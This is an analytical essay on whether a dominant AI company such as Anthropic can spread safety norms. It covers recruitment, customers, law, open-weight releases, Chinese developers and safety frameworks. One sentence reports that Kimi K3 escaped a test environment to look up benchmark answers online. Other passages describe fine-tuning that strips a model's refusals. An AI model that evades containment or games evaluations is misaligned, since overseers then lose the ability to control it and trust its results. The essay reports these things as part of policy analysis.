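# Does commercial dominance let a leading AI developer set global safety norms?

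## The claim that a leading AI company can raise safety standards elsewhere

A handful of companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company that works at or near the highest level of general capability of its day is called a frontier developer. Frontier models write software and help with research, and the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Laws on testing and guarding these models are few and recent, so much depends on what the companies do voluntarily and expect of one another. A practice becomes a safety norm once a developer that skips it can expect criticism or penalties, whether or not a law requires it.

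Anthropic has long argued that a company can improve safety norms by competing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this theory the "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly and still does well pushes its rivals to match it. The commercial version of the argument concerns dominance, meaning the largest or near-largest share of paying customers or revenue in a market for AI models. According to this version, a dominant company has enough influence to set norms for all developers, including those in other countries.

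### What Amodei claims

The fullest recent statement of this claim is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from November. Amodei describes the race to the top as showing by example that responsible practice is possible and using "market-like forces" to bring it about in the rest of the industry. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies away from responsible practice, and offers the race to the top as a counterweight.

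Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because a leader can "pull others upward with more force", and adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A lead therefore also shortens the time everyone has to make the technology safe. Amodei calls this a real tension but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy.

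Amodei had made much the same case on 21 October, when he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, on X. Calvin, who runs strategy for the advocacy group Encode AI, disliked how Anthropic had handled the backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reported Amodei as saying that the strategy only works for a company at the frontier. That overstates his claim, since he wrote in the post, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the forces are "hugely more effective" there. Anthropic has at times gone further than its chief executive. One of Calvin's nine complaints was about a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place", which, if true, would leave a safety-minded company no choice but to race. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled that one better.

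He also listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They include its part in California's safety law SB 53, strict safeguards against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and a wait of about four months before the general release of its Mythos-class models. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Even if all nine were voluntary sacrifices, the theory also requires rivals to have followed Anthropic's example. On biology, some seem to have done the reverse. Constantin reported that, by Amodei's own account, competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's safeguards as a selling point for their own models.

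The acceleration is harder to measure. Calvin's list opened with Anthropic's in-house chip team, its $500 billion in computing deals, the 26% of AI development tasks that Claude now "leads", and the company's heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. That finding covers only Anthropic's own pace, and Amodei's concession is about the only evidence of how far that pace sets everyone else's.

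### How a practice passes from one company to another

Of the ways a leading company might raise safety standards elsewhere, Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. Few people can train a frontier model, and AI companies compete hard for them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a company that loses researchers has reason to address the cause. But Anthropic benefits from this account, and Amodei names neither the companies nor the practices. Recruitment can also spread only practices that candidates can see and care about, and a rival may decide it is cheaper to raise pay.

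Amodei says customers "sometimes" exert the same sort of pressure. They do so most reliably over faults that hurt them. A company that pays for a coding assistant will complain if the assistant invents results, and if one vendor fixes the problem, the others have to follow. This can happen even if the leading developer isn't conscientious. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has itself created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, the methods that make a model behave as its makers and users intend. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. A law firm gains nothing when its chatbot refuses to discuss pathogens, and a biology laboratory may be worse off.

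Amodei mentions the media only in passing, but journalists can use one company's choice to question the others, which the other channels cannot do. For example, once one developer publishes its test results, a reporter can ask another why it has not. Amodei also hopes that detailed public analyses of risk will make outside scrutiny better informed.

Published techniques work differently, because they make it easier to be safe. If Anthropic describes a method for catching dangerous requests, a competitor can use it without caring more about safety than before. The publisher's market share hardly matters, because a good paper from a small laboratory is just as usable. But safety techniques can also make models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Amodei helped develop it in 2017 as safety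 research, and it did much to turn raw language models into products people would pay for.

Contracts are the channel that depends most directly on sales. Many businesses build products on another company's model, and they must accept the developer's terms on forbidden uses, excluded customers or data storage. The more businesses build on a model, the further its terms reach. But the terms don't bind rival developers, and customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. Anthropic drew criticism when it told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, thinks strict data-storage terms, along with cost, held back sales of Anthropic's high-end Fable model.

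Lawmakers are the last channel and perhaps the strongest. When one company already follows a safety practice, legislators have a text to work from and some evidence that the practice is feasible. Once the practice becomes law, it binds even companies that recruits and customers could not have influenced. EU rules can also spread beyond the EU when companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them, which scholars call the Brussels effect. In the United States, Representative Sam Liccardo has proposed a bill that comes close to writing the race to the top into law. A federal centre would define the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk, with the standard set by the safest competitors, and developers that met it would avoid a complicated set of state liability rules.

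In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argues instead that when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, everyone else feels pressure to do the same, so the law has to set a minimum. The two lawmakers disagree about whether developers follow the most careful company or the least careful one.

### Pressure is not the same as adoption

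Steven Adler made the main objection in April 2025, arguing in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* against relying on a race to the top. Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where the work included leading the team that evaluated dangerous capabilities, according to Roots of Progress' profile *Steven Adler*. Adler grants that competition improves some things, such as reliability, because companies hurry to fix problems that customers complain about. But pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, which is what matters for the worst risks. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try every model on the market and use the most permissive. Adler's remedy is to "lift up the floor" with minimum practices that every frontier developer has to meet.

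Adler also noted that Anthropic had not, to Adler's knowledge, claimed that a race to the top would be enough on its own. Amodei's November essay supports this, since most of it outlines legislation. The remaining dispute is over how much the race can do before there is legislation, and for which practices.

A simple rule helps here. Suppose a follower looks only at its own interest. It copies a practice when

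B + R + P > C

where B is the business it wins by copying, R is the value of the recruits it wins, P is the penalties it avoids (fines and lawsuits, but also bad press) and C is the cost. The cost covers staff and computing, and also sales lost to competitors that do not bother. Every figure in the two examples that follow is invented.

The first example is a cheap safeguard, a public report with each new model on tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose it costs a follower $6 million a year. Big buyers have started to ask for such reports because the market leader supplies them, so copying the practice wins the follower $4 million of business. It also saves $3 million on hiring and avoids $1 million of trouble with the press and the courts. The total benefit is $8 million, so the follower copies. If the company that started the practice were tiny and few buyers had heard of it, copying would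 win only $1 million of business. The total benefit would fall to $5 million, less than the cost, and the follower would not copy. In this example, the leader's market position determines whether the follower adopts the safeguard.

One costly safeguard is to hold back a finished model for three months until its defences are ready. If the model would earn $200 million a month, the delay costs $600 million. If the benefits of waiting were ten times those of the report, the follower would gain $40 million in business, $30 million in recruits and $10 million in penalties avoided. That total of $80 million is far less than the cost of the delay, so the follower would release the model without waiting. The leader's influence would have to be seven and a half times as strong for the follower to break even. A fine of more than $520 million would also make waiting worthwhile.

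The delay would cost each developer much less if they all waited, because customers would have nowhere else to go and most sales would be late instead of lost. Each company might then lose $60 million, less than the $80 million it gains. But no company can limit its loss this way by acting alone, and any company that releases its model while the others wait has the market to itself for three months. So the developers might all prefer a joint delay to no delay and still fail to keep one without a law or other enforcement.

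The rule is crude. Some executives adopt a safeguard because they believe in it, regardless of what the rule predicts, and Amodei says that Anthropic has done so repeatedly. B can also be negative, as it may be for strict biological safeguards. Followers can also copy only part of a practice. Publishing a safety policy can bring most of the recruits and good press, while nearly all of the cost comes from keeping to it when a release is at stake. The rule therefore predicts a good deal of partial copying, with followers publishing safety policies sooner than they accept the limits those policies set.

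### Who has led, and at what

If market position can change a follower's decision, it matters who led the market and when. The most widely used figures for American business come from Ramp, which counts the share of companies on its platform that pay each AI developer in a given month. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* showed OpenAI far ahead in the autumn of 2025, and its *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) showed OpenAI still well ahead in January. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in the April figures, which Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) gives the August figures, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives those for October.

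| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | Ramp |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | Ramp |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Ramp |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% | Kitson |
| July 2026 | almost 44% | about 40% | Kitson |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | Marshall |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |

Both companies gained almost seven points between April and May, which looks odd because the share of businesses paying for any AI rose only from just over 50% in March to nearly 56% in July. A change in how Ramp counts seems more likely than businesses rushing to copy each other all at once, so the gap between the two companies, about two points in both months, is safer to use than each company's share.

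The sample is also limited to American businesses, more than 85,000 of them according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), and Kitson notes that many are technology companies. It leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses elsewhere, and misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It counts each paying business regardless of how much it pays, even though Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Paying one company also doesn't imply loyalty to it, since Ramp found that 52% of businesses that use either company use both.

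Other companies lead on other measures. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to the model of their choice, weekly spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's in September, for the first time since February 2024. Marshall also reports an August survey that asked enterprises which platform they mainly use to build AI agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The survey is small, its respondents chose to take part, and the leading platform has changed from month to month.

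OpenAI has been the largest AI company among consumers. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), though that figure is now a year old. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and developers. Less than 20% of its 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, according to its filing to go public, as reported by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). About a third of that revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47% of Anthropic's sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google.

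Anthropic has real business abroad, but a narrow lead among American firms on one company's platform is far from global dominance. In China, Anthropic can barely exert influence through customers or contracts because it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Any influence there has to come through published techniques, governments or example. Chinese developers do sell to Americans. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that their gains had not visibly reduced adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic, but that cheaper models attract some firms for specific tasks.

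A company can lead by selling the most, but also by having the strongest model or being the first to adopt a practice, and these leads often belong to different companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the middle of that year, fewer than 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Any rivals that copied the policy were therefore not copying a market leader. In February 2026, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models and, by Amodei's account, a lead of several months, though only weeks earlier OpenAI had been ahead by 16 points among Ramp's businesses. By July, Anthropic had the most business customers in Ramp's data and the top models on most independent benchmarks, yet Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) found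 it isolated in the industry.

Amodei's wording shifts between these positions. The November essay refers to "the leading company", while the October post refers to a company "at the frontier", a position several companies can hold at once. Neither phrase is specifically about market share. The channels of influence also depend on different kinds of lead. Setting standards through contract terms requires customers. Recruits probably care more about the strength of a company's models and its reputation. Lawmakers looking for a template need a company to have gone first, and its size may matter little, although a large company can afford more lobbying. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, still describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy and grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

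The claim can only be called probable, because there have been few clean tests of it. The relevant episodes run from OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its GPT-2 model to the proposals of late 2026 to slow frontier development. Each raises the same questions. Did the leader have the most sales or the strongest model, or was it merely first? Were the followers rivals at the frontier, or developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run? Did they adopt the restraint itself or only the document describing it, and did they keep to it once it became expensive?

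The hardest part of testing this claim is ruling out other causes. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since the companies all faced the same pressure from regulators. Dates help a little. A rival's framework is decent evidence for Amodei's claim if the rival adopted it before any government asked and soon after losing recruits or customers over safety, but it is very weak evidence if the rival adopted it a month before a legal deadline.

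## Withholding model weights, and the developers who published theirs

The oldest case concerns a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI probably had the best text generator of the day, but it was then a research laboratory with no product to sell, so it had no commercial dominance.

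### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI said it feared that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. So it released the model in stages: a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and gave several universities the larger versions to study, for instance to measure how credible readers found the text.

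OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the question. That period lasted about six months, until August 2019, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a replica of the full model made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, a slightly larger text generator. In November OpenAI, which had seen no strong evidence of misuse, released the rest of GPT-2.

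Some people thought the staged release of GPT-2 was marketing. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it with Anthropic's withholding of its Mythos model and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, though it allows that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The lack of misuse doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to wait, since it could not have known the outcome in February. But the staged release did poorly as an attempt to set a norm, because Salesforce, a far larger company than OpenAI, ignored it within months.

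In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, instead of publishing its 175 billion weights. Customers used an interface (an API) that sent each request to OpenAI's own computers and returned only the answer. OpenAI said it chose this approach because the sales would pay for research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could cut off anyone who used the model harmfully.

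Anthropic and Google also sell their strongest models this way, and it is now the normal practice among the leading American developers. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because a company that sells access to a model saves money by withholding the weights and would do so even without OpenAI's example or any concern for safety. Developers for whom withholding weights was expensive provide a better test of that influence.

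### What a developer loses by publishing

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check requests before the model sees them, check answers before the user does, and ban accounts. It can also repair a safeguard after somebody finds a way around it. Publishing the weights removes all of these controls, because other people can then run the model on their own machines. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) makes the same point about restricting access, monitoring use and updating safeguards.

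The remaining safeguard is the model's own behaviour, chiefly its training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can change that too, with a little more training on examples in which the model complies. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by China Daily, says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released".

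A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less dangerous knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the data they used to train small models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and their other abilities didn't suffer. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. Even so, filtering is one of the few safeguards that a developer can build in before publication and expect to survive for some time afterwards.

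Publishing a model's weights also lets researchers examine the model, lets companies keep their data on their own machines, and prevents any single supplier from withdrawing the model or raising its price. These benefits are part of why so many developers did not follow OpenAI in withholding weights, but each developer also had a commercial reason to publish.

### Why others published

Meta took the decisive step towards publishing weights, partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta still published the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Meta earns its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in an open letter a year later that selling access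 to models was not its business, so publishing them cost it little revenue. He added that Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed system. In July 2025, however, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as models grew more capable.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, started with no advertising business and no customers. It became known at little expense that September by posting the weights of a small model, Mistral 7B, for anyone to use. It then sold access to larger models and helped companies run models on their own machines.

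The Chinese developers had similar reasons, and they also faced American export controls, which limit their supply of advanced chips and make it hard to serve millions of users from their own data centres. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes how open release brings start-ups attention, which helps them attract investors and staff, while other people supply the computers. DeepSeek showed how well this could work when it published its R1 model in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had argued the year before that secrecy gives only a brief advantage in a fast-moving field and that openness attracts talented people.

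Alibaba has a more ordinary motive for publishing weights. It sells cloud computing, and Webster suggests that developers who build on its open Qwen models might send business to Chinese cloud services. It has made some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, available only through its own interface, so its decision to publish a model depends on whether doing so helps sales.

Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, can keep selling subscriptions and access to its interface when other companies host the same model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* cites an analyst, Chan, who argues that wide adoption lets such a company gain influence even though it lacks the hardware to serve everyone. However, Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to the weights of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an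 asterisk)*.

For all these companies, withholding weights would have meant giving up their main advantage over richer American rivals. Publishing weights also attracts recruits, which gave them another reason not to follow OpenAI's norm.

### OpenAI and Amazon publish too

OpenAI, which had introduced the practice of withholding weights, then relaxed it. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. OpenAI said it wanted to reach users who lacked the budget for closed models or needed to run a model themselves, and to offer an American alternative. In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. OpenAI still led the market at the time, but its followers were influencing it.

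OpenAI still took precautions. It filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. It also trained a deliberately malicious version of the model to see what an attacker could make of it, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level of biological or hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework defines as high. It also considered whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and decided that it would not, since existing open models came close on most tests.

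The same question about hacking might have had a less reassuring answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later compared several models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It reported that gpt-oss solved 49.5%, the best Chinese open-weight model in the comparison solved 40%, and GPT-5, the closed model that OpenAI launched two days after gpt-oss, solved 73.5%. OpenAI kept its best model private, but the one it published did better on these exercises than the Chinese models whose success had helped to change its mind.

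People also used gpt-oss. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, the model that had alarmed Silicon Valley.

Amazon followed on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which it also pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon rents out computers on a huge scale, so it can earn money from a free model whenever customers run it on Amazon's machines. It also sells Anthropic's models, and would presumably welcome a model of its own to offer beside them.

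Closed developers would now give up part of their lead by publishing their weights, and how much they would lose depends on how much lead they have left. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that Chinese open-weight models had narrowed the gap to less than a year in some cases, according to China Daily. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which announced that model in July, reported that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI found that it was well behind the best American models at hacking. By October the gap on some tasks had almost closed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3's successor scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

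These gaps limit what a closed developer can achieve by withholding its weights. If OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a dangerous ability behind an interface, a similar ability will probably be available for download within about a year. Software companies can use that time to repair flaws, but the delay lasts only as long as the open developers stay behind. A closed developer can lengthen it only by moving faster or persuading the others to hold back.

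### Testing the word "global"

Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. If a dominant American company can set safety norms worldwide, those developers' behavior should show some sign of it.

Anthropic can't use access to Claude to press Chinese developers on safety, because it doesn't sell to them. It had long barred use of its models from China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever based, that is majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, cannot buy Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. OpenAI has blocked access to its API from China since July 2024.

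Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covert "distillation" of Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers have been copying Anthropic's capabilities without following any of its terms.

American companies also build on Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists the coding start-up Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash among those that have built on Kimi. These companies could in principle ask Moonshot for better safeguards, but DoorDash gives Kimi its lower-level work and seems to have little reason to make the effort.

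Yet some safety language did spread to China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the pledges that mostly Western developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both groups promised to conduct red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to be open about what models can and cannot do. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

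At Seoul, developers agreed to define levels of risk that they would not accept, and to say what they would do if a model reached them. The main difference is that Singer found no such red lines in the Chinese text, though it does have stronger provisions on data security and a line on open-source projects. One would expect this partial copying when general promises are easier to make than limits. Governments were also involved in the copying. Britain and South Korea had organised the Seoul pledges, and the Chinese alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry. That backing may have more influence than a Western company's example could, because earlier pledges from the alliance became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

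Compliance with safety commitments has been weak. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was absent when Chinese developers renewed their domestic pledges that summer. Western compliance was patchy too. The same article describes one serious Chinese safety framework, published with results from tests for dangerous abilities by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. Customers would not have pressed a state laboratory to produce it.

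The state-run think tank CAICT, which launched the December commitments, also tests Chinese models. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the tests have found high risks, but CAICT reports most of the results without naming the models. That weakens any norm, because people can't criticise a developer for failing a test if they don't know whose model failed.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, again ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. None of the nine companies it graded received better than a D+ for "existential safety", and six received an F. The companies below the top three included DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but also Meta and Mistral, two Western open-weight developers, so nationality can't be the whole explanation for the lower rankings. A company that gives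 its weights away has fewer safeguards to be graded on, and perhaps less money to spend on them.

Chinese developers follow binding rules set by their own government. Under regulations from 2023, a company must register a public chatbot with the authorities. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to licensing. The tests for registration cover content, discrimination and other domestic matters. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's AI conference in Shanghai, likewise found that regulators still focus more on controlling information than on catastrophic misuse, and that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal duty rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference also blamed American chip controls, which leave laboratories with less computing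 power for safety tests. China has also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China noted that the article placed no new binding duties on developers.

Until this autumn, the evidence for American influence on Chinese practice was mainly borrowed wording, but then Moonshot deliberately made one of its models worse at hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had reason to expect scrutiny. In July, its Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models, and British and American government evaluators tested its hacking ability. CAISI, the American evaluator, reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

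On 23 October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability rose as this extra training grew, although Moonshot hadn't set out to create it. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises in the model's trial-and-error training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

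To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
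| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The fall from 90.5% to 81% is therefore the difference between unfiltered and filtered versions of the same model, K3. The filtered version fails twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. But the filter removed about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training would otherwise have added to K3's score. This may be partly because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3 kept whatever security knowledge it already had. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Maier calls 81% high for a model that anyone can download. A well-funded buyer could presumably train some of the missing skill back in.

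The removal also seems to have lost Moonshot few paying customers, if any. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The release is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot would do if it stood to lose more customers.

Moonshot may have been imitating OpenAI, which had filtered dangerous data for gpt-oss and then asked whether publishing it would advance what open models could do. Moonshot similarly told AsiaOne that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But filtering was also a published technique by then, and anyone looking for a safeguard that survives publication would soon have arrived at it. The reasons that Maier relays are Moonshot's position relative to closed models, the help that open models give to defenders, and the value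 of letting such abilities spread gradually, none of which refers to another company's practice. Nor did Moonshot copy the American leaders' approach to hacking at the time, which was to vet users, because that is impossible once the weights are public. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, so its capability apparently attracted them more than Anthropic's restraint did.

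Regulation fits the timing better. On 16 October, a week before the announcement, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It exempts access through websites and interfaces. It does cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source releases. Exporters had to start registering some transfers at once. A week is too short to retrain a model of nearly three trillion weights, so Moonshot must have begun filtering before the draft appeared. But Moonshot could have expected the rules, since officials had been talking to large technology companies in July about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. In August, Webster judged it "entirely possible" that the threat of cyberattacks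 on Chinese interests would push Beijing towards control.

DeepSeek's case does not fit this explanation well. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, even though its V4.1-Flash beats the filtered Kimi on Moonshot's own test. If the authorities had been insisting on weaker hacking skills, they would probably have started with DeepSeek. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and a model that made hacking easier for everyone would have given its critics another argument.

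Moonshot's own judgement could also explain the change, without any outside pressure. At K3's score of 33.3%, there was little to remove. At 90.5%, the company would have knowingly published a model that beat DeepSeek's on its own measure. The filter moved Kimi's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it.

Moonshot probably saw the jump in its own tests and expected a government to object, which combines the last two explanations. Imitation of a market leader is the least supported of the three. If Moonshot's conduct depends on the American leaders at all, it does so through the standard Moonshot chose for itself. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, though Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison. The standard restricts Moonshot little while its models trail the closed ones. It also loosens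 whenever a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, so a leader that wants Moonshot to withhold its weights must first keep its own stronger models from the public. Even if Moonshot withholds its weights, an attacker can still download the strongest open model, which is DeepSeek's.

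## The spread of written safety frameworks and pledges

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what safeguards each one triggers. Such policies should spread further than the practice of withholding weights, because they are easy to copy, while withholding weights would have meant open developers giving up their main advantage. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2025. This is probably the best example for defenders of the race to the top, and it happened while Anthropic had hardly any business customers.

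### What Anthropic published in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dealt only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program, for example, is ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that know something about weapons but add little to what a search engine finds. It did not yet define ASL-4 and above, but promised to define each level before training a model of the level below.

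The demanding part was ASL-3. A model reached this level if it substantially raised the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic measured as a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks. A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its original training would get it there. Anthropic assumed that someone who stole a model could train away its refusals, as Gade and colleagues soon did with Llama 2.

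Each level had its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its computers well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal the weights and a government could steal them only at significant expense. Before letting anyone use the model, it had to have world-class experts try for dozens of hours per subject to get dangerous help from it, and fail. It also promised to check automatically for misuse and to store all ASL-3 inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. If Kharazian is right about Fable, terms like these later cost Anthropic sales.

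Anthropic would test for warning signs every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in methods. Anthropic designed the warning signs to appear while a model's effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. A model that came just short of showing the signs at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause training if the signs appeared and the safeguards were not ready, but it has since withdrawn that promise.

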